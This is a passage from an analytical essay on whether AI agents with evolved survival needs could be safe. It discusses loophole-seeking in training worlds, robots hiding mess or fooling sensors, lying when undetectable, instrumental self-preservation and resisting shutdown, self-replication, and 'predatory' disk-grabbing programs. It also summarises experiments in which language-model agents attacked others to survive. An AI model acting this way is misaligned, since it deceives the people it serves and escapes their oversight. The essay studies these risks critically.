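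Other PolyWorld species also found easy solutions. In a world with plenty of food and no barriers, agents ran straight ahead all their lives, always trying to eat and mate, and met enough food and partners by chance. In another, they ran around the edge, where they kept meeting other runners. Yaeger also tried using a measure of the complexity of the agents' neural networks as fitness. Complexity rose to about three times the level in comparable runs with natural selection, but the agents never paid much attention to food. That supports Hahm's distrust of fitness formulas, though the cannibals show that agents can also find loopholes when there is no formula.

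### Specifications in disguise

The kitchen curriculum has the same weakness as PolyWorld. Suppose a full charge is worth 9 points to the robot, and washing the plates loses it 2 points in energy and wear. If the charger works only when the plates are clean, washing them earns 7 points overall. If it works whenever no dirty plates are visible, the robot can hide them instead, losing only 1 point and earning 8 overall. The robot's reward for upkeep is the same in both worlds, but changing the charger's rule changes its best behaviour. Designers who choose that rule are specifying the task as much as designers who write a reward.

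Some specifications can still be easier to build into a world than to write as instructions. For example, designers may want a robot to avoid getting trapped, but a fixed penalty for entering the pantry can't teach it this in every house. With a curriculum, they could build many houses with different doors and let any robot that locked itself in run out of charge. They wouldn't have to define "trapped", because a trapped robot would be physically unable to recharge. The robots might learn to check for a way out, even in houses that the designers had never considered.

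Training worlds are therefore most useful for behaviour that helps the agent anyway. They save much less work when people want behaviour that doesn't affect its survival, such as honesty about a broken glass. To teach honesty, the designers would have to add simulated people who notice lies and withhold electricity, and the robot would again learn to avoid getting caught.

Designers can watch what evolves and fix the training environment, as Yaeger did. But a robot that hides plates only when nobody is looking is harder to spot than a colony of cannibals.

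### Leaving the training worlds

Suppose the designers find no more loopholes, and the robots wash every plate in the simulated kitchens. A real family buys one of these robots and plugs its charger into an ordinary socket, which supplies power whether or not the kitchen is clean.

The robot's behavior then depends on whether it is still learning. If it isn't, it may keep washing up out of habit, or it may have learned something that only coincided with washing up in training, as the CoinRun agents did. If it is still learning from its need for energy, it will gradually discover that dirty plates no longer affect its battery and that cleaning them wastes charge. The family could make charging depend on tidiness, but that would require a sensor to judge the real kitchen, and the robot could learn to fool that sensor too.

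More varied training worlds would normally help with this kind of problem, as they did in CoinRun, where the agents were rewarded for getting the coin itself. But this robot is rewarded for charge, so adding kitchens with ordinary sockets to the curriculum would teach it that it didn't need to clean those kitchens.

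## Human-compatible values: whether agents with evolved needs would care about people

A robot that cared about the family might keep cleaning even when it could get power from an ordinary socket without working for it. Premise 4 is that people could live with whatever selection produces. A dishwasher can meet that condition without caring about people, but a machine that can plan, lie and open locks probably has to want good things for them as well as for itself.

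Humans are the most encouraging precedent. On the usual account, natural selection favoured human ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people love their friends, give money to strangers and write music. Perhaps machines that began with a need for energy could develop similar values.

### One criterion, many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why humans don't simply want to reproduce. Biologists measure reproductive success as inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly counts the copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. An animal could in principle care about nothing else, eating only because it knew that reproduction requires food and having sex only to conceive. No human is like this, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century.

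Yudkowsky argues that brains could learn from rewards long before they could plan far ahead. An early animal couldn't work out that eating sugar in autumn would build fat, which would help it survive the winter and mate in spring. Selection instead favoured animals that liked the taste of sugar. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Adding planning to the old rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them all with a single goal.

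Selection on a single criterion, reproductive success, thus produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". People want sweets, sex, status and knowledge whether or not these lead to more descendants. Contraception is the standard example, because it lets people enjoy sex while preventing conception, which is the reason sex evolved to be enjoyable.

Robots selected the same way wouldn't adopt the designers' measure of fitness as their own goal. If the designers copied the robots whose simulated families were happiest, the robots might evolve to like laughter and tidy rooms, because both accompanied happy families in training. A robot with more options might later satisfy these preferences without the family, by locking them out, keeping the room tidy and playing recordings of laughter.

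Yudkowsky is glad that evolution gave humans so many desires, but notes that he says this as a human. His caveat weakens human evolution as a precedent, because people judge human values using tastes that came from the same process. A second run of evolution might produce creatures equally pleased with their own desires, which humans might find pointless or horrible.

### Did evolution miss its target?

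Some critics think the contraception example proves much less than it seems to. A desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants, because children need years of care. People also want to have children and protect them, and they have always weighed these desires against others. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children are useful workers. Both kinds of society limited their numbers long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglect or infanticide. On this view, couples who use contraception are still following the rewards that evolution produced, and contraception helps them balance those rewards better.

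Another reply is that genetic fitness measures selection but is not its target. Selection acts on particular traits, and the traits it favours change. When soot blackened English cities, birds found dark peppered moths harder to see than light ones, so dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, light moths outnumbered dark ones again. Biologists use fitness to measure how strongly selection favoured each colour. Most people do have the specific desires that selection has steadily favoured, such as the desire to protect their children.

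Both replies suggest that designers could produce a lasting value by selecting for it consistently, which rarely happens in nature. That would help anyone who wanted to select machines for kindness. It is less helpful to the proposal to evolve needs, because the trait that selection would favour most consistently is staying charged. If the critics are right, the kitchen robots will keep wanting charge however much their circumstances change. They will care about the family only if the designers arranged for selection to favour caring about it.

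*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and argues that human intelligence was a huge success in evolutionary terms. If intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, there should be traces of some that died out, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, since few species may have become intelligent enough to build any. Even if the argument is right, it only shows success by the standard of selection. Robots that covered the Earth with well-charged robots would also meet that standard, whether or not they cared about people.

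People who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well, often cite human evolution. They point out that evolution produced brains that learn far faster than genes can change, so human abilities grew beyond anything selection could control. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that this happened for reasons specific to evolution and that ordinary AI training is different. He may be right, but his argument doesn't apply to the proposal to evolve needs, which deliberately recreates fast learning inside a slow process of selection, with rewards that needn't involve people.

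*Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* points out that human values also don't match the human reward system they are learned from, and that this mismatch has occurred billions of times, once in each person. Most people, for example, wouldn't choose to spend their lives with an electrode stimulating the brain's reward centre. Childhood therefore provides better evidence than evolution about what a robot with given needs would come to value, since evolution produced humans only once. The prediction is still hard, because a robot that always recharged in the family's kitchen might come to value the family, the kitchen or the charger.

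### Making people the source of supply

A forum proposal for "computational homeostasis" relies on a machine's self-interest rather than affection. The machine's only drive is to keep its own operation stable. A rising processor temperature or corrupted data counts as pain, and a smooth flow of data at low energy counts as pleasure. A human controls the machine's supply of energy, data and computing power and provides them only in return for something useful. Nobody programs the machine to help people, but helping is supposed to be its best way to survive.

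The plan has three stages:

1. The machine lives in a simulation, where its health is a single number and it solves puzzles for a simulated human.
2. It gets limited control over a real operating system. Its health now depends on measurements such as memory use, and it gets less processor time if it misbehaves.
3. It gets low-level control of physical hardware, on a network with no connection to the outside world.

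In the last stage, the machine's stability would also depend on a regular action that only a human can perform, so that it would always need people.

Giving a robot energy in return for housework resembles employment, and it works only while housework is the robot's best source of energy. Suppose a day's housework uses 4 units of the kitchen robot's energy and the family gives it 10, for a net gain of 6. If the robot finds an unguarded socket where it can get 10 units by using 1, it gains 9 by ignoring the housework. The family can lock the socket, but if breaking the lock uses only 2 more units, the robot still gains 7. To keep the robot helpful, the family must hold the net gain from every other energy source below 6, including sources they haven't thought of. As the robot becomes more skilled, it can break locks with less effort and has more alternatives. Even with no alternative, it could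 get its charge by only seeming helpful, as it could under a written reward.

Relying on an action that only a human can perform creates a different problem. Suppose Anna has to put her thumb on a reader every morning to keep the robot running. The robot then has a strong reason to keep her available. It could be such a good housemate that she wants to stay, or it could lock her in. Similarly, egg farmers need their hens alive and laying, but this gives them no reason to let the hens go where they like.

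Dependence can develop into devotion, as it has in many dogs, which have relied on people for food for thousands of years. But dogs descend from wolves, which live in packs and already had social drives for human breeders to work with. A machine that cares only about its own stability has no comparable drives. The proposal raises the question of whether the idea is too risky to try, since a program with no goal except survival could do irreparable harm if it escaped.

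### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has spent several years trying to work out which drives make humans kind. In *Social drives 1*, he hypothesizes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces much of human social behaviour. Neuroscientists haven't identified this circuit. He divides its effects by whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and whether that other person is thinking about them.

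| | They aren't thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: I want them to be happy. | *Approval Reward*: I want them to think well of me. |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: I want them to suffer. | *Provocation Reward*: I want to pick a fight. |

Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of a machine. The top row lists social drives, which are built-in rewards that depend on other people's feelings or opinions.

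These drives have to respond to thoughts as well as to what a person can see. Byrnes uses a spider to explain why. A genome can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for the fact that a spider is somewhere in the room. If only the sight of the spider caused a bad feeling, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. In his theory, the brain's reward system learns to react to the thought of the spider too. Similarly, Sympathy Reward makes people feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country, and Approval Reward lets them feel proud when they imagine what a friend would think of them.

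Byrnes thinks a reward button can't replace approval. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would only want people to *notice* it following them. In humans, Approval Reward leads to pride in following rules even when nobody is watching. It can also make a distant goal feel good immediately. A person saving for three months to buy a car enjoys telling friends about the plan, or at least imagining their reaction.

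Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward could be disastrous. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that a powerful machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward discourages this because people would object. In the kitchen example, a robot with only Sympathy Reward might slip an antidepressant into Ben's tea when he is sad, but with Approval Reward as well, it might ask him first.

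Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to ignore suffering, since looking away stops the bad feeling as effectively as helping does. People can avoid the feeling by thinking about something else, deciding the victim is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuading themselves the victim is fine. A robot with this drive might respond to a crying baby by moving to a quieter room. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is partly what keeps people from always looking away, because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

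### Linking one agent's needs to another's

Social drives might not need a special design if empathy came naturally to any agent with its own needs. Beren Millidge has argued for something close to this. An agent that has learned to feel bad about its own empty battery might also feel bad when it sees another agent's, because the two situations look alike. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. A robot that felt bad about another robot's battery would soon learn that its own charge hadn't changed, and the feeling would fade.

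Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied a related question with simulated agents. They modelled their first experiment on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a Partner that has none. Each agent's energy is High or Low. At each step, High energy has a 10% chance of becoming Low, and it then stays Low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

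The Possessor earns reward for reducing its drive, as in other homeostatic agents. Its own drive is 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. In some versions, the researchers linked the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, it is certain to stay High and the Partner stays Low, so the linked drive is 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. If it passes the food, the Partner becomes High and the Possessor has a 10% chance of becoming Low, so the expected drive is about 0.37. Passing is therefore much better with the link. Without the link, the Partner's state doesn't affect the Possessor's reward, and eating is always at least as good as passing.

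Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, with 20 training runs for each:

- A Possessor with no link and no information about the Partner rarely passed food.
- A Possessor that could see the Partner's energy but had no link behaved much the same.
- A Possessor with a link that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it.
- A Possessor with both the link and the information was the most likely to pass food when the Partner was Low.

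*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* had already reported the main result. The later paper adds agents that have to infer each other's needs. Each agent's internal state produces an "expression" made of five numbers, a simple stand-in for a face. The Possessor learns to decode its own expressions, then applies the same decoder to the Partner's. The researchers tried this in a small corridor with food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other. The table shows how many steps the pair survived on average.

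| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression, no link | 356 | 368 |
| Has the link only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Has both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

An agent that started at its setpoint and never ate would last about 333 steps in this corridor, so the unlinked Possessors evidently did almost nothing for their Partners. The scores for linked agents varied widely between runs, and training the decoder made a clear difference only for the Possessors with both. Even an untrained decoder kept the Partner alive much longer than no link did, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

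The design almost guarantees that unlinked agents won't help a trapped Partner, because the Partner can never do anything for them in return. In a more informative third experiment, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. The agents therefore depended on each other, much as machines would depend on people under the forum proposal, but without the link they still didn't learn to help. One likely reason is that accidents were rare. Each agent had a 0.05% chance of one per step and, with a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of only about 100 steps, so its chance of an accident within that horizon was about 5%. Agents that planned further ahead might have helped out of self-interest.

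Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a small hand-written controller whose every calculation can be inspected. In a one-step test, the agent gave its food away only if the link was stronger than about 0.91. Giving left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79 and raised its partner's energy from 0.19 to 0.44. When Sanyal fed the link false information about the partner, the agent stopped helping.

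Sanyal also varied how hard it was for agents to maintain their energy in a corridor similar to Yoshida and Man's. When it was easy, agents helped at every link strength from 0.25 to 1. When moving and staying alive used more energy and food provided less, they never helped, even at full strength. The agents had only 18 steps, which may have been too few for helping to bring a benefit. Still, a link that leads agents to help in easy conditions may not do so in hard ones, and a family would most need a considerate robot during an emergency.

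These experiments are good evidence that a simple social drive can produce helping behavior that bodily needs alone don't, but they are poor evidence for premise 4 because the researchers wrote the link into the reward by hand and chose its strength. Selection might produce such a link on its own in worlds where helpers' descendants did better, but neither study tested this. The decoder also worked because both agents had the same body and expressed their states in the same way. A robot that expresses its own state through warning lights would learn very little by using them to interpret Anna's face.

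A project called aintelope is trying to build agents that balance several instincts, based partly on Byrnes's ideas about brain-like AI. Volunteers ran it from 2022 until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began to fund two of its members, Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas, whose tests of bounded needs produced discouraging scores. The team built a simulated savanna. Its report on 2023 describes hackathons, software and a policy on hazardous information, but no results showing whether agents with instincts come to care about anyone.

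### Which creatures count

Even if selection produced a social drive, it might not apply to people. Byrnes argues that agents evolved in a simulation would develop social instincts towards the other agents there, and not necessarily towards humans. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, some prey evolved a strong reward for seeing each other, which shows how such an instinct might begin.

Cannell doesn't expect an agent to care about simulated humans but not real ones, because it would need a strangely specific way to tell them apart. People readily treat animals and even objects as if they had minds, so an agent that grew up among realistic simulated humans should recognise real ones easily. Cannell's simbox proposal therefore relies on testing empathy and altruism in simulation before using them outside it.

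Byrnes thinks the result is much harder to predict, because recognising a mind and caring about it are different things. He believes human social instincts depend on several rough built-in detectors, for faces, voices, smells and touch. These detectors don't determine how people treat animals, and someone who loves a dog may also run a factory farm. An agent that evolved among other agents would have its own rough detectors. When it met humans, it might treat them as friends, as enemies, or as things to which its social instincts don't apply, and Byrnes thinks nobody can predict which.

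Cannell has the better argument if the simulation contains convincing humans whose welfare matters to the agents' success. But such a simulation would be expensive to build, and selection would favour the simplest way of detecting humans that worked. If every simulated human walks on two legs and speaks in full sentences, the agents may not recognise a baby as human and may have no sympathy for it.

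Despite this disagreement, Byrnes and Cannell both think that empathy depends partly on built-in machinery, and that a machine could be highly capable without it. Cannell thinks curiosity and a drive to control one's surroundings are enough to produce a powerful agent, but calls them completely unsafe by themselves. If they are right, agents could succeed in their training worlds without being kind, which counts against premise 4.

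In his 2026 notes, Byrnes lists the wrong "moral circle" as one of three main ways a machine with human-like social drives could fail. It might care too little about people, or so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources people need. He suggests using ordinary image and speech recognition to direct the machine's sympathy towards humans. That gives designers more control than an evolved detector would, but they still have to decide whom the system should recognise.

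### Honesty when nobody could catch a lie

Byrnes's second worry is that good behaviour may depend on a rough balance of power. He is more careful than most people about telling the truth, and when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. This works because people sometimes catch liars. A machine far more capable than anyone around it could find lies that nobody would detect. If it wanted admiration, it could also change people's minds by force so that they admired it.

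Byrnes presents the other side too. People take pride in how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though neither is going to catch them doing wrong. He also notices that he avoids even lies the other person wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he thinks he is right. This suggests that he is honest more because he cares about being honest than because he fears discovery. He concludes that motives like this could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way.

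Byrnes expects a machine trained on human approval to learn "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty, because every action that wins approval came across well, but not every one was honest. He tentatively prefers to start from a built-in dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which might grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, but one person's experience is weak support for a design, and he admits that the plan looks convoluted.

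An evolved robot would probably be at greater risk of becoming dishonest. If it evolved among robots as strong and clever as itself, selection would favour honesty where the others could detect and punish a lie. In a family home, it would live with people who can't follow most of what it does. Even if it had hardly ever lied in the training worlds, it might start lying when it had almost no chance of being caught.

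### When the desire for good results wins

The third failure in Byrnes's notes comes from combining the two drives. Sympathy Reward makes an agent want a particular result, that people feel good. Approval Reward partly makes it want to act in certain ways, such as honestly and with respect for other people's wishes. Byrnes worries that the desire for the result will slowly weaken the desires to act in those ways. A machine that wanted universal bliss but also to respect social norms might gradually change the norms until people no longer objected to the heroin.

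However, a machine that cared about its own conduct might notice what it was doing to people's norms and disapprove. Byrnes also argues that a very weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect and a very strong one would lead to forced bliss, so there should be some strength in between at which it matters without overwhelming everything else. He no longer thinks the problem is insoluble in principle, but he doesn't know what the right strength is.

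Under the proposal to evolve needs, selection would set the strength of the Sympathy Reward according to how well the robots did in their training worlds. A simulated robot that can only cook, clean and fetch blankets may look after people well even if its Sympathy Reward is far too strong, so selection would not correct it. The mistake would show only when a robot with the same drive could also order drugs.

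## Grey goo: survival drives and unchecked replication

A robot that cared only about its own battery would be bad to live with, but one robot can do only so much damage. Machines that copy themselves are more dangerous. If every copy makes further copies, a small population can quickly become enormous, and every machine in it needs materials and energy. *Grey goo* is a name for self-replicating machines that consume resources without limit. K. Eric Drexler popularized the term in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building machines from individual atoms. This section also uses it for software that spreads in the same way.

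### From one replicator to 69 billion

Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, the machine handles a million atoms per second, so it takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. If only the original machine built copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. But the copies also build copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours it has doubled 36 times:

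$$2^{36} = 68{,}719{,}476{,}736 \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

If the machines were made of carbon, all 69 billion together would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. By the nineteenth hour, the population would weigh more than a tonne.

This assumes that the chemicals never run out. In a real bottle they soon would, and the doubling would stop. Grey goo would be a catastrophe only if the machines could use whatever was around them, such as soil, plants and people. Drexler warns, in a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, that dangerous replicators could spread too fast to stop, at least if nobody had prepared. He adds that they need not be grey or gooey, and that they might be "superior in an evolutionary sense" but less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

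Drexler later revised his view. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction", although he still thinks advanced nanotechnology raises serious concerns. He and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that useful manufacturing doesn't require machines that can replicate in the wild. A machine that relies on a factory for its parts, power and instructions can't accidentally replicate outside it, so somebody would have to build grey goo deliberately.

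That is reassuring if engineers design the machines, but less so if the machines evolve by selection, because a machine that needs less from its factory can survive in more places.

### What selection for survival keeps

The objection to evolved needs is that if designers select machines for surviving and multiplying, the winners may be those best at copying themselves and taking resources, with nothing else of value in them. This can happen even if selection doesn't favour cruelty, as long as kindness makes machines less able to survive or multiply.

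Suppose two kinds of household robot can copy themselves. The helpful kind spends some of its energy washing the family's dishes and leaves an average of 1.9 copies per generation. The selfish kind ignores the dishes and leaves an average of 2. If they start in equal numbers, after 100 generations the selfish robots outnumber the helpful ones by $(2/1.9)^{100}$, or about 169 to 1.

The outcome would be different if families gave helpful robots more energy or scrapped selfish ones. The objection therefore holds only if the qualities people value don't help a machine multiply and nobody acts to change that.

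It also assumes that the machines multiply or grow. A need for energy gives the kitchen robot a reason to find its charger, but no direct reason to make more robots.

### Three sources of self-preservation

A machine might protect itself for three different reasons, and only some of them have to do with needs.

| Source | Why the machine protects itself | Which machines it affects |
|---|---|---|
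| Built-in drive | Low charge, damage or being off lowers its reward. | Machines with survival needs |
| Selection among copies | Variants that protect themselves leave more copies. | Any population with copying, inherited differences and unequal success |
| Instrumental goal | It can't achieve its goal if it stops working. | Any machine that has a lasting goal and can plan well enough |

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the best-known case that self-preservation is an instrumental goal. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have this and certain other tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to take computers and energy and to copy itself onto other machines,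 because the extra resources would help it play.

Forbidding this may not work. Omohundro says in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a capable machine will treat a barrier as another problem to solve. For example, a machine given an aversion to changing its own code might build a second program to do the work for it. He also expects machines to protect their goals, because a machine whose goals changed might later work against its present ones. A robot with evolved needs might therefore resist changes to its setpoints, although Pihlakas hopes designers can avoid this by building machines that expect such changes.

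If Omohundro is right, any sufficiently capable robot has some reason to keep itself running, even if it is rewarded for clean plates or a happy family. Giving it needs instead doesn't remove this reason, and adds another that would remain even if the family had no plates to wash.

A built-in drive also requires much less intelligence. Omohundro's chess robot has to understand what an off switch does and plan around it. A robot with a need for energy only has to learn which situations lower its reward.

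Under the proposal, designers find the rewards by selecting among copies of the robots. After the robots leave the training worlds, selection continues only if people or the robots themselves keep copying the successful ones, with differences that later copies inherit.

### Rewards with no upper limit

Some proposed survival-driven machines have no setpoints. Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025), in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, suggest rewarding a language model for "annexed disk space". When the model's program fills its current disk, it has to get more space, for example by deleting, moving or compressing existing data.

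Alhajir and colleagues want a number with no upper limit so that the model always has something left to learn and no human has to judge its work. A program with a bounded need might require 300 gigabytes of disk space, enough for itself and two backups. Once it has them, another gigabyte is worth little or nothing to it. But for a program that is rewarded for disk space, the three-millionth gigabyte is worth exactly as much as the first.

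They call the result "essentially a predatory operating system" and acknowledge that it would be hard to sell. For commercial use, they suggest rewarding the program for the value of a trading account or the number of people who follow it on social media. These numbers have no upper limit either. The program may use any method except editing the number directly, so an agent that hacked its owner's other trading accounts would count as successful.

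A model's progress can slow or reverse even when its reward has no upper limit. When Dodgson and colleagues tested the idea with small models in closed networks, their best lineage made more than half of its total gain in the first round of training. Another lineage, retrained only on its most successful earlier batches, rose from 4.3% of the available space to 11.6% and then fell back to 5.7%. The skills did transfer to Windows machines, which the models had not trained on. There, the final version of the best lineage freed 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the original model. A more capable model with the same reward might not level off so early.

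### Wild and domesticated machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will shape AI even if nobody tries to evolve it. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others.

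Hendrycks thinks AI development will meet all three conditions. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. The systems don't have to reproduce themselves. Web browsers don't reproduce, but Google's Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, is based on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no bad intentions. For example, one company might tell its AI system not to break the law, while a rival tells its own not to get *caught* breaking the law. The rival's system has more options, so it will often do better, and other companies may copy it. Hendrycks expects such competition to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves. He suggests resisting it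 through the design of AI motivations, limits on what AI systems may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and may not breed a dog that attacks people. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that follows only when nobody chooses what reproduces.

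Competition between companies doesn't always make products more dangerous, either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since some people breed dogs to be vicious. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources over many generations.

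For evolved needs, the disagreement comes down to who decides which robots leave copies. If the designers choose the robots that treat a family best, they are breeders, though they may end up breeding robots that only look considerate. If robots reproduce whenever they have enough energy, as agents do in PolyWorld and in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, selection is wild even though the robots are confined. Boudry and Friederich quote an extreme version from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a huge walled park and the winners use it to build their offspring.

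Boudry and Friederich also consider whether a clever AI system might pretend to be tame. They reply that a system has a motive to hide its selfishness only if it is already selfish, so pretence can't explain how it became selfish. That is a good reply when selection is supposed to create selfishness from nothing, but it doesn't help the proposal to evolve needs, which gives machines a stake in their own survival from the start. A capable robot that understood how its designers chose which robots to copy could have a reason to look tame before any selection had taken place.

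### Selection against any controller

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a broader argument, called substrate-needs convergence. It concerns machinery that can maintain itself without people, including by making its own parts. In outline:

1. The machinery's parts and code vary, and they affect the world in more ways than any controller can track.
2. Variants whose effects help them to persist and spread become more common, whether or not anyone intended those effects.
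3. The conditions that suit artificial hardware differ from the ones that people need to live.
4. Given enough time, the machinery will change its surroundings to suit itself until people can't survive there.

None of these steps requires a machine to want anything. If the argument is sound, bounded needs and even real sympathy for people would only delay the outcome.

One objection is that a controller doesn't have to track every effect if it can notice the harmful ones and correct them in time. Cells in the human body vary and multiply, and some become cancerous, but the body often keeps these in check for decades. Landry and Ellen's claim is about the very long run, so a few decades of successful control wouldn't refute it. But the example suggests that how long control lasts could matter a great deal, and Landry and Ellen give no clear way to estimate that.

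Boudry and Friederich, writing about AI in general, suggest another objection. A superintelligent system that could plan its own changes would have little reason to let blind selection shape it. Planning its changes would protect the system's goals, but it would protect people only if those goals included them.

Exact copying may also limit evolution. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that exact copies don't vary, so selection has no differences to act on. A program that copied its own files perfectly could use up resources, as grey goo would, but it wouldn't evolve. In experiments with very small language models, Hintze did produce replication with inherited differences, and selection improved the models. But selection also tends to reduce copying errors, because most errors with any effect are harmful, and a language model can reduce its errors to zero.

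A machine can therefore spread without evolving. If it copied itself perfectly, it might fill every disk it could reach, but its descendants would be no greedier than it was. Copying errors could make its descendants greedier over the generations, though many of the copies wouldn't work.

Hintze finds that reproducing by teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large language model. Large models also need so much computing power that one trying to spread in secret would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

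### How language models behave when they can die

PolyWorld's cannibals are a small example of agents that multiplied by exploiting a loophole. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested language models in a comparable world, a 30-by-30 grid where agents used energy at every step, gained it by finding food, and died when they ran out. They could also share energy, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

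With plenty of food, agents controlled by GPT-4o mini reproduced without anyone asking them to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers used only this model because unlimited growth made the experiment too expensive. In the next experiment they capped the population at 60.

They then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent could extend an agent's life by about 20 steps at most. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence to tell the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

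In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north but warned that it would have to cross a poisoned area and would die soon after stepping on the poison. The table shows how often agents attacked in the first test and how often they followed the instruction in the second.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the instruction despite poison |
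|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When the path was safe, GPT-4o mini followed the instruction in half of its trials, and every other model followed it in all of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of the ordinary two-agent trials.

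Masumori and Ikegami overstate these results when they call them evidence of genuine survival instincts in some models. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each, and a model that attacked a third of the time would still show no attacks in six trials about 9% of the time. A single sentence about a game also apparently removed most of GPT-4o's aggression. The model may have been acting out whatever kind of story it seemed to be in, which explains the change at least as well as Masumori and Ikegami's view that it had been treating the threat as real.

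Another problem with the poison test is that an agent that turned back might simply have worked out that it couldn't complete the task. On the safe path, most models moved 14 steps north. The three models that always obeyed averaged only 6.7 steps when there was poison, probably because it killed them before they reached the treasure.

The experiment shows that language models can fight, reproduce and avoid danger without a reward for survival. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned this from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. If so, imitating people would be a fourth source of self-preservation, and a robot with needs that was built from a language model would inherit it. Other models may not behave this way, since five of the eight tested never attacked. All eight are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

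### What the replies assume

One reply to the grey goo objection is that a machine with bounded needs will stop when it has enough. Even if this is true of each machine, it doesn't limit how many there are. A rabbit stops eating when it is full, but rabbits can still strip a field as their numbers grow. The reply also depends on the setpoints, the levels at which needs are met, staying fixed. If a machine can inherit a higher setpoint for stored energy, and larger stores allow it to make more copies, selection will raise the setpoint.

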